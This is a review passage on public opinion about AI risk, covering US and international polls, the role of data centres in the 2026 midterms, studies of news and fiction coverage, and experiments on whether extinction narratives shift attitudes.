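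Overall concern has held steady, but since 2023 it has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. In 2021 young adults were the least concerned group, and now only people over 65 are more concerned. Excitement among young adults has fallen from 25 to 11 percent. Worry about jobs is a plausible reason, since the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent in two years, the largest increase of any age group. But people who turn against AI for other reasons may also become more pessimistic about jobs, so the figures don't show which change came first.

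Concern about extinction, by contrast, fell between April 2023 and late 2024. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned, 46 percent in all. By November the total had slipped to 43 percent. A late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults, which used almost the same words, found 36 percent, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. Pew's measure of general concern hardly changed over the same period, so most people's unease about AI in daily life seems to have little to do with extinction.

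Individual opinions change more than the totals do. The Annenberg centre interviewed the same 1,241 people in early spring and again in summer 2026. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country hardly changed, but many people changed their answers in one direction or the other. The correlation between a person's two answers was 0.64, so the spring answers accounted for only about 40 percent of the variation in the summer ones.

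### Politics and experience with AI

In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally likely to be concerned about AI causing human extinction, at 42 and 45 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figures were 61 percent among liberals and 44 percent among conservatives, so nearly all of the change was among liberals. The polls did not follow the same people over time, so some of the change could come from shifts in who calls themselves liberal, though 19 points is a lot to explain that way.

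Party loyalty is an obvious possible explanation. President Trump has played down the danger and made AI development a priority, which gives conservatives a reason to dismiss the fear and liberals a reason to adopt it. The polls don't test this explanation, and liberals may have been more willing to believe the warnings or quicker to distrust the companies.

The divide is still much narrower than on many American political questions. In Politico's poll, 70 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The two groups were equally likely to think it almost certain. In the Annenberg survey, 41 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans expected AI's overall impact on the country to be negative. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue, either. When Fox News (2026) polled 1,001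 registered voters in April, 51 percent thought the Democrats would handle AI better and 46 percent thought the Republicans would, a difference within the margin of error.

Other personal characteristics don't predict concern about AI well. The website Clearer Thinking asked Americans in October 2025 about 16 separate concerns, from discrimination to the suffering of AI systems themselves. Demographic characteristics accounted for only 8 percent of the variation in overall concern, and political alignment had no statistically significant effect. This is consistent with worry about AI being widespread, though averaging the 16 concerns could hide differences between groups on extinction alone.

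Using AI seems to reduce general pessimism about it but not the fear of extinction. In the Annenberg survey, 54 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. In YouGov's 2023 poll, however, 63 percent of frequent users were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of people who never used it. Seeing every day what a chatbot can do may convince people that it is useful and also make it easier for them to imagine a dangerous successor. However, the two polls are three years apart, and frequent users in 2023 were early adopters who may have read more about the risks.

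### Which fears come first

More people worry about immediate harms than about human extinction. In a YouGov survey about technology in general, 84 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about its effects on misinformation, 83 percent about privacy, 79 percent about children's development and 76 percent about government surveillance. Only 41 percent were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race.

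The Annenberg centre asked about AI's likely impact in 13 areas, split across its two surveys. Similar subjects got the worst ratings, with 69 percent of people expecting AI to harm privacy and data security, 61 percent children's safety online and 58 percent employment. Medical research was the only area where more people expected good than harm, by 57 percent to 16. The list included no catastrophes, so the results don't show where extinction would have ranked.

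Expectations about jobs have worsened quickly. In April 2025, Quinnipiac found that 56 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and eleven months later 70 percent did. Pew's figure rose from 64 to 71 percent between 2024 and 2026. But people are much less worried about their own jobs. In YouGov's spring survey, 41 percent of employed people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry, and 36 percent were concerned about losing their own job or having their hours or pay cut. The same survey found that 46 percent expected AI to be bad for society, but only 28 percent for their own lives. Much of the fear is therefore about effects on other people, which respondents know about mostly from what they have heard or read.

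Quinnipiac asked people to choose between misuse and loss of control. Fifty-two percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so. Another 12 percent had no opinion, and 2 percent volunteered that neither would happen. Someone can be afraid of both, so the answers show which fear is stronger, not how many people have each one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from the same month, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

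The greater fear of misuse fits the public's low opinion of the people in charge of AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet about half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction are sincere, and only 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. Many Americans apparently believe the executives' warnings but don't trust them to deal with the danger. These views are consistent, and roughly what one would expect from the argument about competition between companies.

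### How much the fear matters to voters

Pollsters use the word salience for how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Jain reports that just 6 percent of voters in The Argument's poll put AI among their two most important issues, and that 25 percent thought extinction from AI likely but left AI out of their top two. Since 27 percent called extinction likely in total, only about 2 percent did both. So even among the few voters who gave AI priority, only about a third seem to have expected extinction, hardly more than among everyone else. (Rounding makes that third very approximate.)

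Jain thinks people can expect the end of humanity and still care more about petrol prices because the danger stays theoretical until they see AI's effects in their own lives. Opinion could then move quickly, says Jain, who compares this with the Supreme Court decision that ended the national right to abortion, whose political effect the polls did not capture until it happened. Alternatively, some of the 27 percent may only have been agreeing with the question, and others may believe the danger is real but think no politician can do much about it.

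People also express preferences that don't decide their vote. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71 percent preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. A voter can have that preference and still vote for an opponent because of taxes or immigration.

Polls around the November 2026 midterm elections gave mixed evidence on whether AI had become a major issue. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial (23 percent) or major (33 percent) factor in their vote for Congress, and the Associated Press found that about a quarter of voters called AI data centres crucial (Lundry, *Data Center Doldrums*, 2026). But in an NBC poll in October, only 3 percent had named them as the most important issue facing the country (Reason, *It was a data center election after all*, 2026).

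The figures are compatible, because voters in the exit poll could call as many issues important as they liked. Ninety percent said government corruption was a crucial or major factor, and 89 percent said the same of the cost of living, 74 percent of the war in Iran, 73 percent of immigration enforcement and 56 percent of AI. On average, voters rated nearly four of these five issues as crucial or major. Finding out which issue matters most to them requires a question that makes them choose.

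An experiment by the polling firm TrueDot shows how easily such questions inflate an issue. Days before the election, the firm randomly split 1,952 registered voters into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half first whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and then how much. Only 33 percent of that half said data centres had influenced them. OpenAI paid for the poll and had an interest in a low figure, but the random split makes the 24-point effect of the wording credible. TrueDot also found that 3 percent named data centres as their top issue, the same share as NBC found.

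Opposition to data centres themselves was strong. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found large majorities against having one built nearby, both nationally and in every closely fought Senate race. Lundry gives CBS's national figure as 76 percent, with 87 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans opposed. Voters in ten states also decided 47 local measures, and the side that wanted to restrict data centres won 46 of them. In the Annenberg centre's surveys, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49 to 61 percent between early spring and summer.

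Most of this opposition doesn't seem to be fear of AI, though. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centres, 23 percent said higher electricity bills and 15 percent said harm from AI. A Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters is clearer evidence. They split evenly, 40 percent to 40, over data centres in the country as a whole, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent in their own town. Someone who feared what AI might do to humanity would have little reason to object less to a data centre in another state.

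Lundry concludes that the election was about the cost of living, and that data centres were a visible part of that problem that voters could vote against. Reason gives data centres more weight, noting that nobody would have named them as a top issue in 2024. But it concedes that Democrats who featured them in advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, perhaps because Republicans had also turned against data centres, leaving the parties little to disagree about. Both accounts treat electricity prices as the main worry.

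Politicians may still conclude that opposing the industry helps them win elections. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken a hard line on data centres. According to Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, well-funded groups that favour faster AI development struggled to turn spending into victories. But most Republicans who opposed a local data centre voted Republican anyway, so for many people the issue did not decide their vote.

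### Other countries

Americans are among the most pessimistic people in the world about AI. GZERO Media (2026) describes a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, published in June. People who thought AI would make society worse outnumbered those who thought it would make society better by the widest margin in the United States and Canada, followed by France, Britain and Germany. Nigerians were the most optimistic, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil.

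The German result fits the earlier study by Brauner and colleagues, in which the German public rated AI's risks well above its benefits. In Britain, worry about AI was still growing in September, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

Just over a third of Public First's respondents ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. That is far above the 6 percent in The Argument's poll, but the two results are hard to compare because a concern for the next five years need not be a priority at the next election, and many of the 15 countries are very different from the United States. The most common fears were job losses, loss of human control over advanced systems and misuse by bad actors. Many people described AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety, so this fear is not limited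 to Americans.

The usual explanation for the national differences is economic. Many people in rich countries have office jobs that AI might take over, and workers there worry especially about white-collar and entry-level jobs. People in poorer countries more often expect AI to bring growth and opportunities they now lack. This explanation is plausible, but a comparison of 15 countries can't establish it, because rich and poor countries also differ in their politics, news media and experience of earlier technologies.

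GZERO Media also mentions Nigeria's young, tech-savvy workforce. Youth alone can't explain Nigeria's optimism, because young Americans are now among the most pessimistic. In the Annenberg survey, 47 percent of adults under 30 expected AI's impact on the United States to be negative, compared with 30 percent of those over 65. The difference may depend on whether young people expect AI to open careers to them or close them off.

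Some of the gap between countries may come from how the surveys work rather than from different views of AI. People in some cultures are more likely to give pollsters positive answers, and surveys in poorer countries often reach city dwellers and graduates more easily than everyone else. These are the people most likely to gain from AI, so Nigerians and Indians as a whole could be less optimistic than the survey suggests.

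## Studies of news coverage and fiction

Most people have never seen an AI system do serious harm, so what they know about its dangers comes largely from news and fiction. Most content analyses, which count the themes in published texts, find that news about AI is more positive than negative and that little of it is about human extinction. These findings don't fit the popular theory that alarmist media created public fear of AI.

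### Thirty years of the New York Times

Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched all of the more than 3 million articles that the New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016. They kept the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which left just over 8,000. They chose paragraphs because whole articles take too long to label and a single sentence often makes no sense by itself.

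Three paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small tasks, read each paragraph and rated its relevance to AI and its optimism or pessimism on five-point scales. They then ticked any specific hopes and concerns it expressed, such as better healthcare or loss of control. Fast and Horvitz dropped the irrelevant paragraphs, averaged the ratings and grouped the results by article and year.

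Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the period. Both kinds became much more common after 2009, as AI coverage grew. The concerns changed more than the overall tone. In 1988 a typical complaint was that AI had fallen short of what was promised. By the 2010s, the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI had more than tripled since the 1980s, and worry about jobs had also risen sharply.

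The tripling is a rough figure, because the workers marked only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, an average of fewer than eight a year. A mention counted if even one worker ticked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it selected did not express that concern. Requiring two ticks removed those errors but missed 41 percent of the genuine cases.

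They also trained a program on the coded paragraphs and ran it on posts from Reddit, where mentions of loss of control also rose between 2010 and 2015. The trend was therefore not limited to one newspaper, but reporters and Reddit users may have been reacting to the same events, such as the warnings from Hawking and Musk.

### Coverage since ChatGPT

That study ends more than six years before the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and AI is now a much bigger subject. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) examined 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles and found that the share containing both an AI term and a risk term rose from 0.31 percent in 2016 to 7.7 percent in 2025. An article could contain both without being about the dangers of AI. Topic labels assigned by software can also mislead. For example, Shen's measure of news about misinformation peaked mainly when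 the Journal was reporting on AI regulation.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which collects media reports of harm, notes that incidents seem to be getting more attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study for the European Commission and Parliament, Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues used software to classify the tone of 293,729 articles from mainstream outlets around the world. Positive articles predominated throughout the period from January 2022 to July 2025, and fewer than 30 percent were negative. However, many of the positive headlines were about start-ups winning awards or investment. Some of the negative ones were about insolvencies, and a reader could see many stories like those without becoming afraid of AI.

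Other reviewers agree about the general pattern. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage evaluated AI positively and emphasized economics. But the best-known newspapers may be more careful. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of three leading US dailies, found a cautious tone and more attention to everyday uses than to speculative futures. Articles were more positive when only the people who made or sold an AI tool discussed it.

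Journalists can also make AI seem unstoppable without praising it. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between 2020 and 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, the newspapers often presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as uncertain, and compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães thinks this served the big technology companies. A reader who believes AI is inevitable may fear it and still see no point in trying to restrain it.

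### An index of anxious headlines

In *An Alien in the Newsroom*, Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) built an index of "AI anxiety", the impression that AI is an alien force, independent of the people who make it. They built it because a headline can be unsettling without being negative. They collected 1,682 headlines from the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch, using one national and one regional newspaper each from Britain, France, Germany, Spain and the United States.

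Sanguinetti and Palomo scored each headline on nine features. A headline scored higher if AI was the one acting, if the verb described something humans do, if the wording pointed to the future or to uncertainty, or if it mentioned a danger such as AI escaping control. Naming particular people and places lowered the score. So "Will AI take your job?" would probably score higher than "Galician hospital tests software that reads X-rays". They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that combines features that tend to vary together into a few scores. They added up three of these scores and converted the total to a scale from 0 to 10.

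After the launch, the number of headlines rose fivefold and the average anxiety score rose by about 11 percent. The score fell by 7 percent in the national papers but rose by 61 percent in the regional ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that regional newsrooms with little experience of the subject were less prepared to cover it well.

Part of the rise in the regional figure probably reflects a change in which papers were writing about AI. La Voz de Galicia, which had the lowest anxiety score of all ten papers, published about three-quarters of the regional headlines before the launch but only about a third afterwards. The other four regional papers had published roughly two dozen headlines between them before the launch. In addition, some of the nine features, such as easy words and frequent pronouns, are signs of clickbait more than of fear.

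The idea behind the index is still useful, because a writer's grammar can present AI as a tool or as an agent, and people dispute which it is. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 and interviewed 57 AI professionals. They found three main disputes about AI: whether engineers design its abilities or the abilities emerge from scale, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow its development or speed it up. The second dispute closely resembles the division Field found among AI researchers.

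### How much of the news is about extinction

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort the harms mentioned in 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could mention several harms.

| Kind of risk | Share of articles reporting harms |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job loss and political deception | 50.6% |
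| Legal and rights-related, such as loss of privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as relying on AI too much | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

These articles made up only 38 percent of the AI articles in the sample, so fewer than 3 percent of all the AI articles mentioned an existential risk. The figures are approximate. The sample lacked many paywalled newspapers, and two of the researchers coded about a thousand of the harms by hand and judged that the model had put about 15 percent of them in a plainly wrong category.

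*Artificial intelligence in the public debate* (García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues, 2026), a study of the Spanish press, seems to contradict this. It covers 2,705 articles from six news outlets in the year after ChatGPT's launch. "Risks to civilisation and humanity" were the largest category, at 27.7 percent.

But that is a percentage of the 547 statements containing the Spanish word for "risk". Such a sample may overrepresent extinction, because people talk about the "risk of extinction", while a report on redundancies may never use the word "risk". The category also covered autonomous weapons and disinformation campaigns. Its 152 statements came from at most 152 of the 2,705 articles, or less than 6 percent. In both studies, therefore, the most extreme danger appeared in only a small share of AI news.

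That small share came in bursts. In Spain, mentions of risks to humanity peaked in April, May and November 2023, and García-Orosa and colleagues link the peaks to the open letter calling for a pause, the one-sentence statement on extinction and an international summit on AI safety in Britain. The November link is convincing. But the statement came out on 30 May, so it can account for little of the May peak. A more likely cause is earlier news that month, such as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to speak freely about the dangers.

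### Differences between countries and political camps

*Anthropomorphizing AlphaGo*, by Nathaniel Ming Curran and colleagues, compares how Chinese and American newspapers portrayed Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo in covering its March 2016 win over the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Because the newspapers were reporting on the same five games, any contrast comes from the newspapers and their societies rather than from the event, although Go also means much more to Chinese readers than to American ones.

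Broader comparisons lack this advantage but cover more of the news. In the 27-country study, existential risks appeared in 9 percent of European articles that reported harms, and least often in African articles that did so. That fits the optimism of Nigerians in opinion polls. But African outlets also mentioned societal risks more often than outlets in any other region, so their readers were aware of AI's harms.

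Political leaning affects which dangers journalists cover. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second study of six countries, found that right-leaning American outlets emphasised misuse by malicious actors, while left-leaning ones emphasised social, economic and environmental harm. Across the 27 countries, right-leaning outlets also mentioned existential risks more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 percent versus 6.8 percent).

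By September 2026, liberals in the United States had become more afraid of extinction than conservatives, even though conservative newspapers had mentioned it more often. The comparison is loose, because the coverage studied ended two years earlier and came from many countries, but it suggests that people's fears depend on more than how often their side's newspapers mention a danger.

### What fiction offers

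Fiction provides much of the language for these fears. Fast and Horvitz explained "loss of control" to their coders with two examples from films: Skynet, the military computer that attacks humanity in *The Terminator*, and *Ex Machina*, in which a robot outwits the men who test her.

In their 2019 study "Scary Robots", Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal presented eight common stories about AI to a nationally representative sample of the British public. The stories form four pairs, each with a hope and a matching fear.

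| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI lets people live much longer | Inhumanity: people lose what makes them human |
| Ease: AI frees people from work | Obsolescence: nobody needs people any more |
| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people prefer machines to one another |
| Dominance: AI gives people power over their enemies | Uprising: AI turns against people |

Only two of the eight stories, those in which AI makes life easier or longer, aroused more excitement than concern. Two others that were meant to be hopeful worried people more than they excited them. Sanguinetti and Palomo cite a survey of more than 5,000 people by Laura Sartori and Giulia Bocca with similar results, except that even immortality aroused a high level of concern in that survey. Neither survey shows that fiction caused the concern, because people may dislike the idea of machine-made companions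 without having seen a film about them.

Evidence that directly links film viewing to attitudes is limited, and some of it associates films with less fear rather than more. In a 2016 study, S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues asked nearly 400 older Americans about robots they remembered from films. Those who recalled more of them were less anxious about robots. Familiarity may have reassured them, or people who are comfortable with robots may watch more science fiction.

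Experts on AI's cultural role tend to blame stories for confusing the public. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars from fields including computing, literature and ethics in the summer of 2020. The scholars, one of whom spoke of a "story crisis", thought the dominant stories were extreme. In the hopeful ones, AI solves every problem or works like magic, while in the fearful ones it takes over the world or threatens people's jobs and safety. The scholars wanted more stories about what people want from the technology and about ordinary life, such as AI that helps with cleaning, gardening or care of the elderly.

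Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews show what the experts believe about the stories, not which stories exist. The experts may have remembered the most dramatic ones best. The American dailies studied in *Disappointment or hype?* gave more attention to everyday uses of AI than to speculative ones, though that study is more recent and covers news rather than films.

### How stories could shape fear

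News and fiction may shape fear of AI partly through repeated exposure. In the 1970s the communication researcher George Gerbner argued that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to see the real world as more like the one on screen, which is far more violent. Applied to AI, his theory predicts that people will worry most about the dangers they hear about most often.

The order of people's worries in the polls roughly matches news coverage, which mentions deception, job loss and privacy far more often than extinction. Coverage may have shaped these worries, but reporters and the public could also both be responding to harms that already exist.

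The second mechanism is what the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic. People judge how common or likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. After seeing pictures of a plane crash, many people feel that flying is more dangerous, although the accident rate has hardly changed. People have no real case of an AI overthrowing humanity to remember, but almost everyone can picture a film in which it happens.

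The availability heuristic, the tendency to judge a risk by how easily examples come to mind, could explain how mostly positive news might leave people afraid. Readers are more likely to remember one interview with a scientist who fears extinction than a hundred articles about start-ups raising money. The heuristic would also affect people who dismiss the danger. Someone who pictures a robot with a gun may find the idea ridiculous and never consider a software agent that copies itself to other computers.

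### Amplified and dampened risks

In 1988 Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed a theory, called the social amplification of risk, to explain how societies come to worry a lot about some risks and very little about others. News of a hazard passes through scientists, journalists, officials, campaigners and friends, any of whom can strengthen or weaken the message or change its meaning. People's reactions, such as boycotts and new laws, then become news themselves. For example, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had no detectable effect on public health, but it greatly increased opposition to nuclear power. Radon, a naturally occurring gas that seeps into houses and causes thousands of deaths from lung cancer every year, gets much less attention.

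In the Spanish study, journalists accounted for 28.6 percent of the voices speaking about AI's risks, governments and regulators for 25.6 percent, companies for 21.5 percent and academics for 15.9 percent. Ordinary people and non-profit groups together made up only 8.4 percent.

García-Orosa and colleagues think some company representatives may be promoting talk of extinction to distract politicians from regulating the harms AI does now. Their evidence is mostly critics saying so in the articles, which shows that people suspected this but not that they were right. Other speakers played down the danger, including a Spanish professor of AI who compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

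The theory is harder to apply to AI than to radon. Researchers can estimate how many people radon kills and show that the public worries too little about it. Nobody knows how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, so anyone who says the media have exaggerated the danger is assuming that it is small. Coverage can still be compared across risks. Environmental harm made up less than 2 percent of the total in both the Spanish and the 27-country study, yet most Americans came to oppose building a data centre nearby, probably more because of electricity bills than news coverage.

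### From what people read to what they believe

Fast and Horvitz used the New York Times as a proxy for public opinion, but news coverage and public opinion can differ a great deal. Sanguinetti and Palomo cite a Latin American index in which 42 percent of online news was optimistic about AI and 13 percent was pessimistic. On social media, 23 percent of opinions were optimistic and 31 percent were pessimistic.

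Some researchers still infer the effect on readers from the text alone. Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025) analysed nearly 70,000 headlines to examine how alarmist language contributes to negative perceptions of AI, but headlines alone can't show how readers responded to them.

Comparing trends helps only a little in judging whether news coverage affects public concern. Coverage of generative AI and American concern about AI both rose steeply around the start of 2023. By March 2025, the number of articles in the European Commission's collection had nearly halved, but Pew's measure of concern had barely changed. The early coverage may have had a lasting effect, or people may have formed their opinions in other ways, such as by using chatbots themselves.

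Fear of AI could also be a cause of alarming coverage. Anxious people may choose alarming stories, and editors publish more of what their readers click on. A survey that finds more fear among people who follow alarming news can't show whether the news frightened them or their fear drew them to it. Distinguishing these explanations takes an experiment, such as the one a team at the University of Zurich ran with warnings about AI.

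## Experiments on what changes people's minds

Reading a few alarming headlines makes people slightly more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. The best evidence comes from three online experiments by Hoes and Gilardi at the University of Zurich, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The experiments included 10,800 people in total, most American and the rest British.

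Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. The first read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second read about AI's immediate harms, the third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but be similar in style. They also registered their hypotheses in advance, which prevents researchers from searching the results for a comparison that happens to show an effect.

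In the first study, in February 2024, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various harms. They then realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. In the second study, in May, they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third, in June, they asked 4,800 new participants all three questions.

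The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average ratings. Results in bold remained statistically significant after a correction for the many hypotheses tested.

| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | **+0.28** | | **+0.25** |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | | | +0.31 |
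| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | **+0.18** | | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An increase of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up one point on the five-point scale while the rest stay the same. That is about 6 percent of the scale's range. On the ten-point scale, the effect was only about 3 percent of the range and could be due to chance. So the headlines probably had a small effect.

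Participants rated existential harms as less likely than immediate ones, and thought AI was less capable of causing them. Even people who had just read about extinction worried more about immediate harms. Participants rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, although extinction would be worse than a biased hiring program. The rating scale may partly explain this, because someone who gives bias an 8 has little room to rate extinction higher.

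### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi wanted to test a common complaint about warnings of extinction, that they distract people from the real harm AI does. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, argued in Scientific American in 2023 that people should focus on that harm and not on "end-of-humanity hype". An editorial in *Nature* made much the same case that year. Critics often add that the distraction suits technology companies. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo had warned in 2016, before ChatGPT, that misguided fears about AI could divert resources.

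If the complaint were right about the public, reading about extinction should have made people less concerned about bias, false information and job loss. In the second study, these readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, as predicted, but the difference narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger third study. Based on that third study's reported figures, any fall in concern was probably less than about 0.2 points out of ten. In the first study, the extinction headlines increased concern about immediate harms, perhaps because they made people more suspicious of AI in general.

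So people apparently don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI's dangers, but institutions do have fixed budgets and calendars. If a parliamentary committee has ten days for hearings on AI and uses four of them on extinction, it has six left for everything else, however concerned its members are about bias. Research funders and newspaper editors face similar choices. We can't tell from Hoes and Gilardi's experiments whether warnings about extinction have taken funding from other work, delayed a law on discrimination or pushed a story off the front page. To find out, researchers would have to examine grants, legislation and news coverage before and after major warnings.

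Existential risks appear in only a small share of news articles about AI, so the scope for distraction there looks limited. The political version of the complaint is harder to dismiss, because a handful of ministers and officials could be distracted without any change in public opinion.

### Human-like wording and frightening content

Headlines scored higher on Sanguinetti and Palomo's index of anxious headlines when they showed AI acting or doing something human. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such wording affects readers. They gave Americans seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Half read versions that described AI in human terms. For example, one version mentioned how the models "think and make the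 decisions they do", while the plainer version mentioned the mechanisms behind them.

The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues measured 13 opinions, including who is to blame when AI causes harm and whether people might lose control of it. When they combined the results for the two technologies, they found evidence against a meaningful effect on 12 of the opinions and an unclear result for the other. Headlines that make AI sound like a person may therefore be less frightening than assumed in the index, though years of such language could still have an effect that one sitting does not.

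Content mattered more. Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and were less confident in safety testing. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors of about 147,000 for the change in views of AI's effect on society and 37 for the change in confidence in safety testing. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if reading had an effect than if it had none, so it doesn't measure how large the change was.

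The result on safety testing is also less certain than its factor suggests, because participants answered different questions before and after reading, always in the same order. If the second set tended to produce gloomier answers, confidence would have appeared to fall even if the articles had no effect. The question about society avoids this problem because it was the same both times. The results on loss of control, the most relevant topic, were inconclusive. Views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed, so the articles did not simply make people more pessimistic about everything.

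Hou and colleagues included this group mainly to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all. Their test compared people's answers before and after reading, without a control group, so it is weaker evidence than the main experiments.

Shorter messages have less effect. In a nationally representative American survey published in 2021, Brewer, Wilson and their co-authors showed some people a sentence about AI improving lives and others a "Pandora's box" sentence about its dangers, including the end of humanity. Support for developing AI was 59 percent among those who read the hopeful sentence, 55 percent among those who read the frightening one and 58 percent among those who read neither. Pictures of menacing AIs from films had no effect by themselves, but they changed the effect of the sentences. This is slight evidence against the theory that a frightening image is enough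 to make people fear AI.

### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about the case for near-certain extinction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the views of 89 of the roughly 180 attendees before and after the event.

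The average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose by about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median moved up a whole band, from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent, though 54 people stayed in the same band, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent.

The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject changed their minds most. Nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The experts may have already taken the arguments into account, though ten people are too few to say much about experts.

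The event is much weaker evidence than an experiment. Everyone there had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. People who had just listened to a speaker may also have wanted to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. To answer the question, they had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the estimates both times. Without a control group, nobody can separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of attending the event. If the organisers had taken more sign-ups than they had places and drawn lots, they could have surveyed the people who missed out for comparison.

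Soares, who wants an international halt to superintelligence, co-wrote the survey paper. His involvement is a good reason for someone else to replicate the survey, though the paper discusses most of these weaknesses.

### What stories add

Stories can help people think of dangers they would otherwise miss. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 45 people to describe the possible benefits and harms of a medical AI system. One group started straight away. Another first read short AI-generated stories in which such a system helped or hurt someone, and a third read the stories and also discussed them with simulated experts.

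In the group without stories, 79 percent of the harms fell into three of 17 categories: damage to health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and loss of privacy. The other groups' answers were more varied. Zhao and colleagues measured this variety with Shannon entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly across categories. It was 2.33 bits without stories, 2.93 with stories, and 3.70 with stories and discussion. Answers divided evenly among about 5, 8 and 13 categories would have the same entropies.

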